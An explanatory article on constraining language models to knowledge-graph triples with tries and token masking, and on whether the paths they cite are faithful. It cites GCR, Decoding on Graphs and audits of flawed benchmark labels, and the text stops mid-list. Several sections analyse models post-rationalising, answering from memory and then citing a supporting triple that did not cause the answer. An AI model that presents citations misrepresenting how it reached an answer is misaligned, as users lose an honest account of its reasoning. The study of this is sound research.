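# Constraining language models with knowledge graphs, and whether their source attributions are faithful

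## What does it mean for generated text to respect a knowledge graph and to cite it?

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples. Each triple joins two things by a named relation and is written (subject, relation, object), as in (Paris, capital of, France). Well-known public examples include Wikidata, Wikipedia's volunteer-edited sister project, and the older Freebase, which closed in 2016 but is still used in research for testing. Large language models sometimes write fluent statements that are false, so many systems now pair a model with a graph. Many of these systems show a few triples next to the answer, much as an article cites its sources. Whether the text keeps to what the graph contains is a separate question from whether the model relied on the triples shown. A good part of the literature confuses the two.

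### Triples, paths and hops

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, treat a knowledge graph $G$ as a set of triples $(e, r, e')$, in which $e$ and $e'$ are entities (people, places, films) and $r$ is the relation that joins them. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *RouterKGQA*, also let the object be a plain value such as a date or a number. A path is a chain of triples in which each starts at the entity where the last one ended:

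$$(e_0, r_1, e_1),\ (e_1, r_2, e_2),\ \dots,\ (e_{l-1}, r_l, e_l)$$

The number of triples, $l$, is the path's length in hops. A model can write something that looks like a path but contains triples that are not in the graph. Path conformance means that every triple in the written path is in the graph.

Luo and colleagues give the two-hop example of Alice, who is married to Bob, who is the father of Charlie, and remark that one could infer that Alice is Charlie's mother. That is a reasonable guess, but she could also be his stepmother. The graph contains both triples but not "mother of", so a conclusion can be wrong even when every step in the path behind it is in the graph.

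The number of hops in a query can differ from the number of facts a person would count. In Freebase, a query for Robert Pattinson's films goes from the actor to an unnamed node that represents a performance, and then to the film, so one fact takes two triples. Wikidata does roughly the reverse by attaching extra details, such as the venue of Barack Obama's marriage, to a single triple.

### How a model writes, and what it already knows

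A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question $q$ and everything it has written so far. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

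This formula does not include a graph. After the words "place of birth", the model can continue with any city, and only its training makes some cities more likely than others. Graph-constrained reasoning, the method of Luo and colleagues, multiplies a token's probability by zero if the token would leave the graph. If the model writes a path before the answer, the answer's tokens depend on the path, the question and the trained weights. The path can therefore influence the answer, but the formula does not specify how much.

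Language models have a lot of parametric knowledge, which is what they can state from their weights with no source supplied. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions about Wikidata entities, supplied no facts, and let them use what they knew. They scored 0.299 on a scale from zero to one. Luo and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on a popular test set without any graph, and it gave at least one right answer to 55.5% of the questions. This knowledge makes it hard to tell where an answer came from. If the model already knows a person's birthplace, a right answer is not evidence that it read the triple.

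### Questions, test sets and scores

Most of this research uses the task of knowledge graph question answering. A system receives a question and a graph, matches the names in the question to entities in the graph, and returns the entities that answer the question. Some systems translate the question into a formal query and execute it. Others retrieve part of the graph and place it in the model's prompt (GraphRAG), or let the model explore the graph as an agent through successive tool calls. The triples that any of these systems must follow to reach the right answer form what Canedo calls the answer path. The test sets identify this path through a reference query in SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs.

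Three test sets recur. WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) has 4,737 questions with queries over Freebase. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has 34,689 questions built from WebQSP. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, used a program to add conditions to WebQSP queries and turn the results into clumsy English, which crowd workers then rephrased. For example, "What movies has Robert Pattinson starred in?" became "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" According to *PGDA-KGQA* (2025), WebQSP questions typically need at most two hops and CWQ questions up to four. LC-QuAD 2.0 has 30,000 questions over Wikidata, which Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues, in *LC-QuAD 2.0*, built from query templates. Some questions need one fact ("Who is the screenwriter of Mr. Bean?"), and others need two connected facts, a count or a date.

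Two scores are used with them, Hit and F1. Hit gives a question full marks if any correct answer appears anywhere in the output. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the system listed). In an example from *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024), the right answer is "apple" and the system lists "pear, apple, banana". Hit is 1. Precision is one third and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5. A stricter score, Hits@1, checks only the first item and gives 0. Papers use these names inconsistently. The same paper treats it as a mistake to compute Hits@1 by looking for any overlap, but Yuan and colleagues define it that way two years later. Canedo's F1 compares the tokens of the answers instead of the sets of entities.

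A worse problem is that many of the reference answers are unreliable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples by hand and judged only 52% of WebQSP items, 49.3% of CWQ items and 38% of items from the two versions of LC-QuAD correct. One WebQSP label answers "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" with "2005". Another names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. The samples were small (100 items for WebQSP, 300 for CWQ, 60 for LC-QuAD), and the auditors marked down badly posed questions as well as wrong labels. Papers in this literature count an answer as correct if it agrees with the label, even when the label is false. Yuan and colleagues report that their system matches the labels on about 90% of questions in both Freebase sets. If the audit is anywhere near right, many of those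 matches are with labels that the auditors would reject.

### A right answer with a wrong path

Luo and colleagues give an example in which a model's answer contradicts the path it wrote. Asked where JaMarcus Russell, a former American football quarterback, is from, their model without the constraint wrote the path "JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Tampa" and then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct. With the constraint, it wrote the path to Mobile and answered "Mobile". If we treat the path as the model's citation, this example raises four separate questions.

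| | Writing freely | Held to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Is the path in the graph? | No | Yes |
| Is the answer true? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the cited triple support the answer? | No | Yes |
| Did that triple help to cause the answer? | Probably not | Unknown |

A program can check whether the path is in the graph by looking it up, but that doesn't establish that what the path states is true, because the graph may not match the world. For example, a path that ends at Humala may still be in Freebase even if it is no longer true.

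In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a test for support. A source P supports a statement s if a reader would agree that "According to P, s". The source can be a web page or part of a knowledge graph. "According to a triple that puts Russell's birthplace in Tampa, Russell is from Mobile" fails the test. If the model had answered "Tampa", the citation would have passed even though the triple is false, because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures. Support may also require some reasoning, as in their example of deriving George Harrison's age at an album's release from his birth date and the release date.

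It is harder to tell whether the path influenced the answer. A model that copied its answer from the path would have written "Tampa". This model wrote the right city and added the state, which the path does not mention, so the answer very likely came from parametric knowledge, though this is an inference from one output. Writing "place of birth" may still have led the model to read "from" as a question about birth, in which case the path contributed to the answer without supplying the city.

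The constraint corrected the evidence shown in the output, but we can't tell from the output whether it also changed where the answer came from. The same model had produced Mobile right after writing Tampa, so it didn't need the correct triple to reach that answer.

Cases like Russell's are common. When Luo and colleagues removed the constraint on CWQ, the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that was in the graph.

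### When a citation is faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the definition that fits the causal question best. They wrote it for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers, but a triple can take the place of the document. A citation that links a statement to a source is faithful if:

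1. the source was among those that the system supplied as context;
2. the source supports the statement;
3. the source had a causal effect on the statement.

Support is therefore necessary for a faithful citation, but neither support nor causation is enough on its own. A citation to a source that shaped the answer without stating it is not faithful in this sense, because the source fails the second condition.

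A model can meet the first two conditions and fail the third by post-rationalising, which means answering from parametric knowledge and then looking for a source that agrees. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Germany's capital. One document in the prompt states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from parametric knowledge and cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful. It may also cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" occurs there, and that citation is both incorrect and unfaithful. A reader can catch the nightlife citation but not the other one, because a model that had relied on the first document would have cited it in the same way.

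Researchers disagree somewhat about how to detect the difference. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that input and output alone cannot reveal it, and uses activation patching, a technique that alters a model's internal signals to find the components that influence its citations. Wallat and colleagues agree that internals matter, but they also propose two conditions that an experimenter can check without examining the model's internals. If someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited source, the model should either change its statement or reach it in some other way. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Their experiment builds on the second condition.

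The condition about altering the source allows the model to keep its statement and rely on other evidence or on memory, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the original citation was unfaithful. A changed answer is more informative because it shows that the source made a difference in that case. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract and that no single test is likely to be sufficient. An evaluation can at least keep the scores separate. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately rates whether the answer is right, whether the cited titles match the expected ones, and whether removing a source changes the answer or the citations.

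### Three meanings of one word

The word "faithful" has three different meanings in these papers. Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if it can be found in the graph, which is path conformance. Wallat and colleagues point out that much work on retrieval uses "answer faithfulness" to mean support. In interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the prediction, so calling it faithful is a causal claim.

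The constrained answer about Russell is faithful in the graph and retrieval senses, but we don't know whether it is faithful in the interpretability sense. So when Luo and colleagues report 100% faithful reasoning, they mean that every correct answer came with a path from the graph. The figure doesn't measure what produced the answers. "Grounded" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean that a fact was in the prompt, that it supports the text, or that the model used it.

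### Why triples are easier to test than documents

A passage of text usually states several facts, and other passages may repeat them in other words. Deleting the passage removes all of its facts at once, and if an experimenter edits only one sentence, the next may still reveal the old fact. Even judging whether a passage supports a claim requires a human reader or a trained classifier.

Because a triple is a single item in a set, a program can check that it is there, delete it, or replace its object without changing the others. For Russell, the obvious intervention is to change Mobile to Tampa in the graph and ask again. If the answer becomes Tampa, it depends on the triple. If the model writes the path to Tampa but still answers Mobile, it is answering from memory.

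Researchers have begun to run experiments that change the graph data available to a model. Canedo kept every prompt at 50 triples and left the answer path in place, but replaced the surrounding triples with ones about unrelated entities. This separates the effect of the triples' relevance from the effect of their number. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, removed the entities that an agent had cited and asked the question again. As a control, they removed an equal number of uncited items, because deleting anything from a graph can disrupt the agent.

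Although a knowledge graph is made of discrete triples, removing an entity also removes its links to other entities, and removing a single triple does not always remove the information. For example, a graph without Russell's place of birth may still record that he went to Williamson High School and that the school is in Mobile. If the model gives the same answer after the deletion, that answer could come from the model's memory or from the remaining triples, and the experimenter has to rule out one before attributing the answer to the other.

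## How can a decoder be made to write only facts that the graph contains?

Constrained decoding checks the graph while the model is choosing its next token, instead of looking up each triple after the model has written it. It gives a probability of zero to any token that would lead to a triple outside the graph, so the model has to pick another.

### From valid names to valid facts

Researchers first used the technique for names. In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020), De Cao and colleagues trained a model to read a passage and write the title of the Wikipedia page that a phrase in it refers to. To keep the model from inventing titles, they restricted it to the real ones, which they stored in a trie, a tree of token sequences in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. For example, "Mobile, Alabama" and "Mobile Bay" share the branch for "Mobile" and then divide. Once the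 model has written "Mobile", a program follows that branch and finds the tokens that may come next. The time this takes depends on the length of the text so far and hardly at all on the number of titles, which is useful when there are millions of them.

*GenIE* (Josifoski et al., 2021) extended the idea to triples. It writes out the facts in a text as triples, using only entity names and relations from a given graph. But it can combine these into a triple that the graph doesn't contain. If "JaMarcus Russell", "place of birth" and "Tampa" are all permitted, the model can write that Russell was born in Tampa. GenIE has to allow new combinations because extraction is meant to find facts that the graph lacks. A system that answers questions from a graph needs a stricter rule, so its trie has to hold whole facts.

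### Turning the graph into permitted text

Luo and colleagues put whole paths in the trie. Their method, graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), starts at the entity that the question mentions, $e_q$, and runs a breadth-first search. The search visits everything one hop away, then everything two hops away, and so on up to a limit of $L$ hops. GCR writes each path it finds as a line of text, with arrows between the names and relations and a marker at each end. The model's tokeniser splits these lines into tokens, and the token sequences go into the trie:

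$$W = \mathrm{BFS}(G, e_q, L), \qquad T = \mathrm{Tokenizer}(W), \qquad C_G = \mathrm{Trie}(T)$$

$W$ is the set of paths written as text, and $T$ is the same set tokenized. The trie depends on the starting entity, so questions about different people need different tries.

The size of the trie depends heavily on $L$. If every entity had 50 outgoing triples, there would be 2,550 paths within two hops, 127,550 within three and about 6.4 million within four. A low $L$ keeps the trie small but excludes any answer more than $L$ hops away. This is less of a problem for CWQ than its four-hop questions suggest. *Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) merged Freebase's unnamed nodes into single triples and found that the shortest path from the question's entity to the answer was longer than one hop for only 28.58% of the CWQ questions it used. However, the shortest path to an answer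 is not always the one the question asks about, which causes problems in training.

### Masking the next token

The trie works as a function that returns one for a permitted token and zero for any other:

$$C_G(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_1, \dots, w_i \text{ begins some path in the trie} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GCR multiplies the model's probability for each token by this value. For a path $w$ of $n$ tokens and an answer $a$ that follows it,

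$$P(a, w \mid q) = P(a \mid q, w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\; C_G(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the model can't write a path that leaves the trie. The first factor, the probability of the answer, doesn't include $C_G$, so the model writes freely again after the path ends.

Once the forbidden tokens are at zero, the remaining probabilities no longer add up to one. Li and colleagues avoid this by applying the mask a step earlier, to the logits, which are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. They set the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity and then apply the usual softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, this amounts to dividing each surviving probability by the sum of the survivors:

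$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)\,C_G(w)}{\sum_v p(v)\,C_G(v)}$$

At any one step, the rescaling does not affect which permitted token comes first, although over a whole path it can change the ranking.

### A worked example

Take the question "In which state was JaMarcus Russell born?" and a graph with five triples:

- (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile)
- (JaMarcus Russell, school, Williamson High School)
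- (JaMarcus Russell, team, Oakland Raiders)
- (Mobile, state, Alabama)
- (Williamson High School, city, Mobile)

A two-hop search from Russell finds five paths. Three are the single triples about Russell. The other two continue from Russell's birthplace to Alabama and from the school to Mobile. For simplicity, suppose that every name and relation is one token, although a real tokeniser would split most of them. The probabilities below are made up.

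| Last token written | Model's own probabilities | Permitted next | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaMarcus Russell | birth state 0.40, place of birth 0.30, school 0.08, team 0.02, all others 0.20 | place of birth, school, team | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 |
| place of birth | Tampa 0.50, Mobile 0.40, all others 0.10 | Mobile | 1 |
| Mobile | state 0.54, county 0.30, end of path 0.06, all others 0.10 | state, end of path | 0.90, 0.10 |
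| state | Alabama 0.90, all others 0.10 | Alabama | 1 |
| Alabama | end of path 0.80, all others 0.20 | end of path | 1 |

At the first step, the model gives the highest probability to "birth state", a sensible relation that this graph lacks, so the mask removes it. The three permitted relations have a combined probability of 0.40, so the program divides each one's probability by 0.40. At the second step, the model gives Tampa a higher probability than Mobile, but Mobile is the only token on the branch, so its probability rises from 0.40 to 1. The finished path has a probability of 0.75 × 1 × 0.90 × 1 × 1 = 0.675. Without the rescaling, as in GCR's formula, the path's score is about 0.047.

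At the second step, the graph allowed only one option, so it determined that the path went through Mobile, whatever the model had learned in training. The same is not true of the answer that follows the path.

### Keeping several paths

One path is often not enough, because the first choice may be wrong and many questions have several answers. GCR therefore uses beam search, which extends each of $K$ unfinished paths with every permitted token and keeps the best $K$ results.

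With $K = 2$, the decoder first keeps "place of birth" (0.75) and "school" (0.20) and drops "team". The school branch can only continue to Williamson High School, where it can either stop or go on to the school's city. Suppose the probability of stopping there is 0.70. The two surviving paths are then the one to Alabama, with probability 0.675, and the one that stops at the school, with probability 0.14. Both are in the graph, but only the first helps answer the question.

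The path writer adds a provisional answer after each path. A second, general-purpose model then reads the question, the $K$ paths and the provisional answers, and gives the final answer. It can ignore the school, and for a question about an actor's films it can collect a different film from each path. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, that the path constraint doesn't apply to the provisional answers or to the step that combines them.

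Masking requires control over the token probabilities at every step, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely give. Using two models lets GCR limit this requirement to the model that writes paths, and a small open model can do that job. The second model only has to read text, so it can be closed.

### Training the path writer

The mask restricts the model to paths that exist, but does not indicate which one answers the question. GCR's path writer also does not have the graph in its prompt, so at the first step it has to choose between "school" and "place of birth" without information about where either leads.

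Luo and colleagues deal with this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. For each training question they find the shortest paths in the graph from the question's entity to the known answer, and they train the model to write such a path followed by the answer. The training pushes up

$$\log P(a \mid q, w) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

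which is the logarithm of the earlier product. The constraint drops out because every training path comes from the graph, so $C_G$ is one at each token.

Training on shortest paths means nobody has to mark the correct path by hand, but some of the shortest paths will be wrong. Suppose the question about the toy graph is "In which city did JaMarcus Russell go to high school?" The answer is Mobile, and the path that supports it takes two hops, through his school. The shortest path is a single hop from Russell to his place of birth. A model trained on that example learns to offer a birthplace as evidence about a school. Its answer would be true and its triple would be in the graph, but the triple would not support the answer. Li and colleagues note that in these test sets, too, the shortest path may be shorter than the correct one.

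### GCR's accuracy and cost

With Llama 3.1 8B as the path writer, GCR reached a Hit score of 92.6 on WebQSP using ChatGPT as the second model, and 75.8 on CWQ using GPT-4o mini instead. These are the best results for each test set, and Hit is the more generous measure. Many of the labels are also doubtful.

Luo and colleagues also removed each of the two models in turn, and the scores fell both times. Removing the second lowers the scores because every provisional answer then counts, including those that follow from useless paths.

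More surprisingly, a fine-tuned path writer with 0.5 billion parameters did better than an untuned one with 70 billion. Writing paths requires knowledge of the particular graph's conventions, such as Freebase's unnamed nodes. A small model can learn these conventions from examples. The mask does not supply them, and a large model's far greater knowledge of the world is of limited help.

Luo and colleagues compared GCR's time and token use with that of an agent, *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), in which a language model explores the graph interactively. At each hop, the model chooses among relations and entities, then decides whether to continue or answer. Each decision needs a new prompt. Think-on-Graph took 16.14 seconds and 7,069 tokens per question, while GCR took 3.60 seconds and 231 tokens.

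Part of the difference in tokens is because the figures count only the models' input, while GCR's path writer does much of its work in its output, where it develops several paths at once. GCR uses fewer resources than an agent, but it was slower in this comparison than GNN-RAG and RoG, ordinary retrieval methods that take paths from the graph and place them in the prompt. GCR also requires fine-tuning the path writer first.

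### Alternating between facts and prose

GCR writes a complete path before it writes anything else. Decoding on Graphs (DoG), the method of Li and colleagues, lets the model write one triple, comment on it in ordinary prose, write another triple, and so on until it gives an answer. The triples have to form what they call a well-formed chain, which meets two conditions:

1. Every triple in the chain is in the graph.
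2. Every triple contains at least one entity that the question mentions or that an earlier triple contains.

The second condition is looser than the rule for a path, because a triple in a chain can attach to any earlier entity, by either end. This suits questions with more than one condition, such as which Robert Pattinson film Erwin Stoff produced. A chain can state that Pattinson was in the film and then that Stoff produced it. GCR would more naturally generate two paths, one from each man, and the second model would have to connect them through the film they share.

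DoG enforces the conditions with a small working graph, $G_q$, which at first holds only the triples that contain the question's entity. A trie built from $G_q$ limits what the model can write as its first triple. When the model has written a triple $(e_i, r_i, e_i')$, the program adds every triple that shares an entity with it:

$$G_q \leftarrow G_q \cup \{(e, r, e') \in G \;:\; \{e, e'\} \cap \{e_i, e_i'\} \neq \emptyset\}$$

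It then builds a new trie. In the Russell example, the working graph starts with the three triples about Russell. If the model writes that Russell was born in Mobile, the graph gains the two triples that contain Mobile, and the next triple can be any of the five. The mask is off between triples, so the model might write that this shows where Russell was born. The mask comes back on only when the model produces the marker that opens a new triple.

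DoG's trie grows one triple at a time, so it never has to hold every long path. If each entity had 50 triples, the trie would start with 50 triples and gain about 50 at each step, while GCR's trie would hold millions of paths at four hops. But rebuilding the trie takes time, and Li and colleagues found DoG slower than the same prompt without a constraint, although the model does the same number of computations.

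DoG can also keep several chains at once, scoring each by the sum of its triples' log probabilities. On CWQ, keeping three chains instead of one raised Gemma 2 9B's result from 70.77 to 74.10, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 75.55 to 76.16.

The method needs no fine-tuning. The prompt contains a few worked examples and the full graph as text, which shows where each relation leads before the model selects one. Including the full graph helps some models more than others. On 2WikiMultihop, where every question needs at least two hops, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 83.31 with the full graph in its prompt and 76.22 with only the current working graph, while Llama's score on WebQSP hardly changed.

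A graph must be small to fit in a prompt. For WebQSP and CWQ, Li and colleagues ranked the triples against the question with a text-embedding model, which scores how similar two pieces of text are in meaning, and kept about 120. The language model can write only facts that survive this filter, and a relevant triple with unusual wording may be dropped before decoding begins. For 2WikiMultihop, they built the graphs by having another language model, Gemma 2 9B, extract triples from Wikipedia passages, so some triples in these graphs may be wrong.

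### How much the mask adds to accuracy

DoG's experiments are a good test of masking because Li and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without the mask. Across three models and three test sets, the mask raised the share of questions with a correct first answer by 0.45 to 3.41 percentage points.

They also checked the triples on the 2WikiMultihop questions that come with a reference path. Between 11% and 20% of the triples broke one of the two conditions without the mask, and none did with it. Yet accuracy on that test set rose by only two to three points. The models had evidently been reaching many right answers despite bad triples, and the mask can still allow valid triples that are irrelevant to the question. On questions that need more than two hops, the overlap (F1) between Llama's triples and the reference path rose from 66.80 to 79.93, but Gemma's rose only from 68.07 to 68.79.

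What goes into the trie seems to matter at least as much as the mask. Li and colleagues replaced the graph of about 120 triples with a smaller one chosen by GNN-RAG's retriever, a neural network trained on WebQSP and CWQ. These are the results on CWQ, with two chains kept wherever the mask was on:

| Model | Larger graph, triples without mask | Larger graph, triples with mask | Smaller graph, direct answer | Smaller graph, triples with mask |
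|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.14 | 76.08 | 74.89 | 84.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.48 | 72.56 | 68.51 | 80.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.42 | 73.71 | 71.38 | 84.37 |

With the mask on in both cases, the smaller graph added 7.5 to 10.7 points. The table has no column for the smaller graph with unmasked triples, so we can't tell how much of the final score the mask contributed. The retriever learned Freebase's relations, so it did badly on 2WikiMultihop, whose relations mostly follow Wikidata. Even on WebQSP, adding the retriever to DoG lowered all three models' scores slightly.

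None of these scores are comparable with GCR's. Li and colleagues dropped every question whose graph did not contain the answer, because they wanted to test reasoning over a graph and found that the models otherwise answered from what they had learned in training. This suits their purpose, but it removes the cases where a system should report that the graph has no answer.

### Constraints that work differently

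Some systems restrict the model's options without a trie of complete facts. *FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) uses keywords to retrieve relevant entities and relations from the graph, and the model builds its path from these step by step. As in GCR, a beam search keeps several candidates, but here the language model judges whether each step follows and ends the search once the answer can be deduced from the path. This addresses relevance, which a trie does not check, but the model's judgement can be wrong, a risk that looking up a triple in the graph avoids.

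OntGQA, a 2026 system, uses the graph's ontology, which specifies the types of things that exist and the relations that can hold between them. According to Liu and colleagues, it restricts reasoning to compatible types and relations. A type rule alone is weaker than a trie of paths. It would stop a model from naming the Oakland Raiders as someone's birthplace, because a team is not a place, but it would allow Tampa even if the graph did not list Tampa as that person's birthplace.

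The same survey covers Conformal Path Reasoning, which addresses how many paths to keep. GCR fixes this number, $K$, in advance. The conformal method uses calibration questions to choose sets of paths that should contain a correct path at a chosen rate. This guarantee is statistical: it applies across many questions, and it depends on the new questions being similar to the calibration questions.

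Another approach is to let the model write first and check its output afterwards. In RouterKGQA, Yuan and colleagues train a model to write a path together with any extra conditions in the question. If the graph has no such path, an agent searches for a repair. A program then turns the corrected path into a SPARQL query, and the database returns the answer. GCR prevents the model from writing an invalid path but lets a language model write the final answer, while RouterKGQA allows an invalid path at first and takes the final answer from the graph. That answer can still be wrong if the query does not match the meaning of the question.

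### Results with newer models

The GCR and DoG experiments used language models from 2024 or earlier, which much stronger models have since replaced. There is little evidence about newer models. Liu and colleagues cover work up to August 2026, but the only experiment they describe that turns off a path constraint is GCR's.

The closest recent result comes from *NaviGATE* (Peng, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which uses the newer Qwen3-VL 8B on a related task: filling in the missing entity of an incomplete triple from text, images and the rest of the graph. The correct triple is not in its graph, so a trie of existing facts would forbid the right answer. *NaviGATE* therefore uses a trie of entity names, much as De Cao and colleagues did, with the same minus-infinity mask and rescaling as DoG. On a graph of 15,000 entities, the system ranked the correct entity first for 36.1% of queries with the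 constraint and 34.8% without it. This gain of 1.3 points is within the range that Li and colleagues found, but it measures the benefit of restricting the output to existing entity names, not to existing facts.

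## What does a hard constraint guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Luo and colleagues claim "zero hallucination" for GCR, but they define the phrase narrowly. It means that every path the model writes is in the graph. The constraint does achieve this. If $W$ is the set of paths that the search put in the trie, then every completed path $w$ satisfies

$$w \in W \subseteq \{\text{paths in } G\}$$

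The mask allows the end marker only where a path in $W$ ends, so the finished text is one of the paths in $W$. The search built $W$ entirely from triples in $G$.

This argument holds for any graph and does not depend on what the language model has learned, so it would apply even to a model with random weights. Luo and colleagues tested their path writer, which they had trained on Freebase, with tries built from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts, and from a medical graph. The guarantee still held in full, but the improvement in score varied. With ChatGPT as the second model, the score rose from 79 to 85 on 100 common-sense questions and from 64 to 66 on 100 medical ones.

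### Real triples that do not prove the answer

In one of GCR's published successes, the model was asked "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?" The correct answer is Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Without the constraint, the model wrote a path from Ferguson to a child, "Mabel Rose Ferguson", and from her to a parent, Alyssa Mastromonaco, whom it gave as the answer. With the constraint, it wrote a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas and from Thomas to a parent, Hirsi Ali, and answered correctly.

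Both triples in the second path are in the graph, but they show only that Ferguson and Hirsi Ali have a child together, not that they are married. Ferguson also has children from an earlier marriage, so the same two relations could lead to his former wife. They could also lead from Thomas back to Ferguson himself. The trie permits each of these paths if the graph contains its triples.

The training method may have encouraged this shortcut. Freebase links spouses through an unnamed marriage node, so getting from one to the other takes two triples, the same number as going through a child. GCR trains on all the shortest paths to an answer, so a couple with children can supply both routes as training examples. The unconstrained path about Mastromonaco used the same two relations with false names, which the mask replaced without changing the reasoning. This suggests that the pattern came from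 the model and not from the trie.

It is hard to know how common such paths are. Luo and colleagues had a language model rate the logical coherence of GCR's paths from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9. A 4 means a mostly coherent path with minor assumptions or weak steps, which describes the Ferguson path fairly well. These ratings are only a model's judgement, with no human labels to check them against, but they suggest that many paths need an assumption that the graph does not supply.

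### What the ablation measures

Luo and colleagues report that 100% of GCR's correct answers came with a path from the graph. The mask guarantees this, so the result confirms that the software works but is not an experimental finding.

The results without the constraint are more informative. On CWQ, the figure fell to 48.1% while accuracy hardly moved. On WebQSP, both fell significantly.

On CWQ, the mask repaired many paths but very few answers. More than half of the correct answers had not needed a path from the graph. Some of the paths outside the graph may still have contained true facts that Freebase lacks or names differently. On WebQSP, the mask did improve the answers, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the model having fewer paths to search.

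Their measure leaves out wrong answers, which also come with paths that exist in the graph when the constraint is on. When asked which electorate Anna Bligh, a former premier of Queensland, represented, GCR generated a path from Bligh through a government position to its jurisdiction and answered "Queensland". The right answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane.

Because GCR's mask blocks any path that isn't in the graph, a reader can't use path conformance to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Without the mask, a path that is in the graph would be some evidence that the model recalled the facts correctly, and a path that isn't would be a warning.

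Constraints improve accuracy more when they apply to the answer itself. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) used a trie to make models choose a label from a long fixed list. Every output was then a valid label, and accuracy was highest with the constraint in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Without it, at least 95% of outputs were valid in only 8 of the 24. An invalid output is always a wrong answer in that task, whereas in GCR an invalid path is often followed by a right answer.

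### When the right path is not in the trie

GCR's search begins at an entity that other programs have picked. For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues use spaCy, a language-processing library, to find the names in the question, and ColBERTv2, a retrieval model, to match them to entities in the graph. If ColBERTv2 matches the basketball player Michael Jordan to Michael I. Jordan, the machine-learning researcher, every path in the trie is about the researcher, and the model can write only triples that are in the graph but describe the wrong person.

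The hop limit can also exclude the right path. GCR's main experiments limited paths to two hops. Luo and colleagues tried limits from one to four on WebQSP and found that two worked best, because longer paths brought in more irrelevant material. On CWQ, F1 was 64.54 for one-hop questions, 62.44 for two-hop questions, and 43.82 for questions with three or more hops. The correct answers in that last group must have come from something other than the full path, such as a shortcut, a path from another entity in the question, or parametric knowledge.

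The graph may also be wrong. If it still lists Ollanta Humala as Peru's president, the mask can force the model to write his name even when the model gives the correct name a higher probability. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that graphs contain errors and gaps, and suggest checking paths against other sources, such as web pages.

In all these cases it would be better for the system to report that it found no suitable path. GCR's path writer can't do this, because the trie has no entry for "none of these" and the decoder has to keep choosing permitted tokens until a path ends. When Luo and colleagues asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*, the graph did not contain the actor, William Roache, and GCR answered "Ken Barlow".

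A programmer could add an entry for "no path" to the trie, but GCR's training would not teach the model when to use it, because every training example includes a path to the right answer. The second model writes freely, so it could decline to answer, but the path constraint does not make it do so, and training a model to abstain is a separate technique.

Before rescaling, the decoder computes the combined probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$, $Z_t$, which could serve as a warning. In the worked example about a player's birth state, the values were 0.40, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.80. Their product is about 0.07, so the model, writing freely, would rarely have stayed within the trie at every step. Rescaling discards this information. A low product does not prove that a fact is missing, because the model may have preferred another name for the relation, but a system could use it to decide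 which paths to check.

### Graphs with missing facts

A fact may be true even if a graph query for it returns nothing. Liu and colleagues explain this using the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple means "unknown" rather than "no".

The effect of a gap depends on where it is. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, took 1,050 questions that each came with a small graph of supporting triples and removed up to about 30% of the triples. They did this in four ways:

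- at random
- by relation, starting with the most frequent
- next to the question's entity, but not touching the answer
- at the answer or one hop from it

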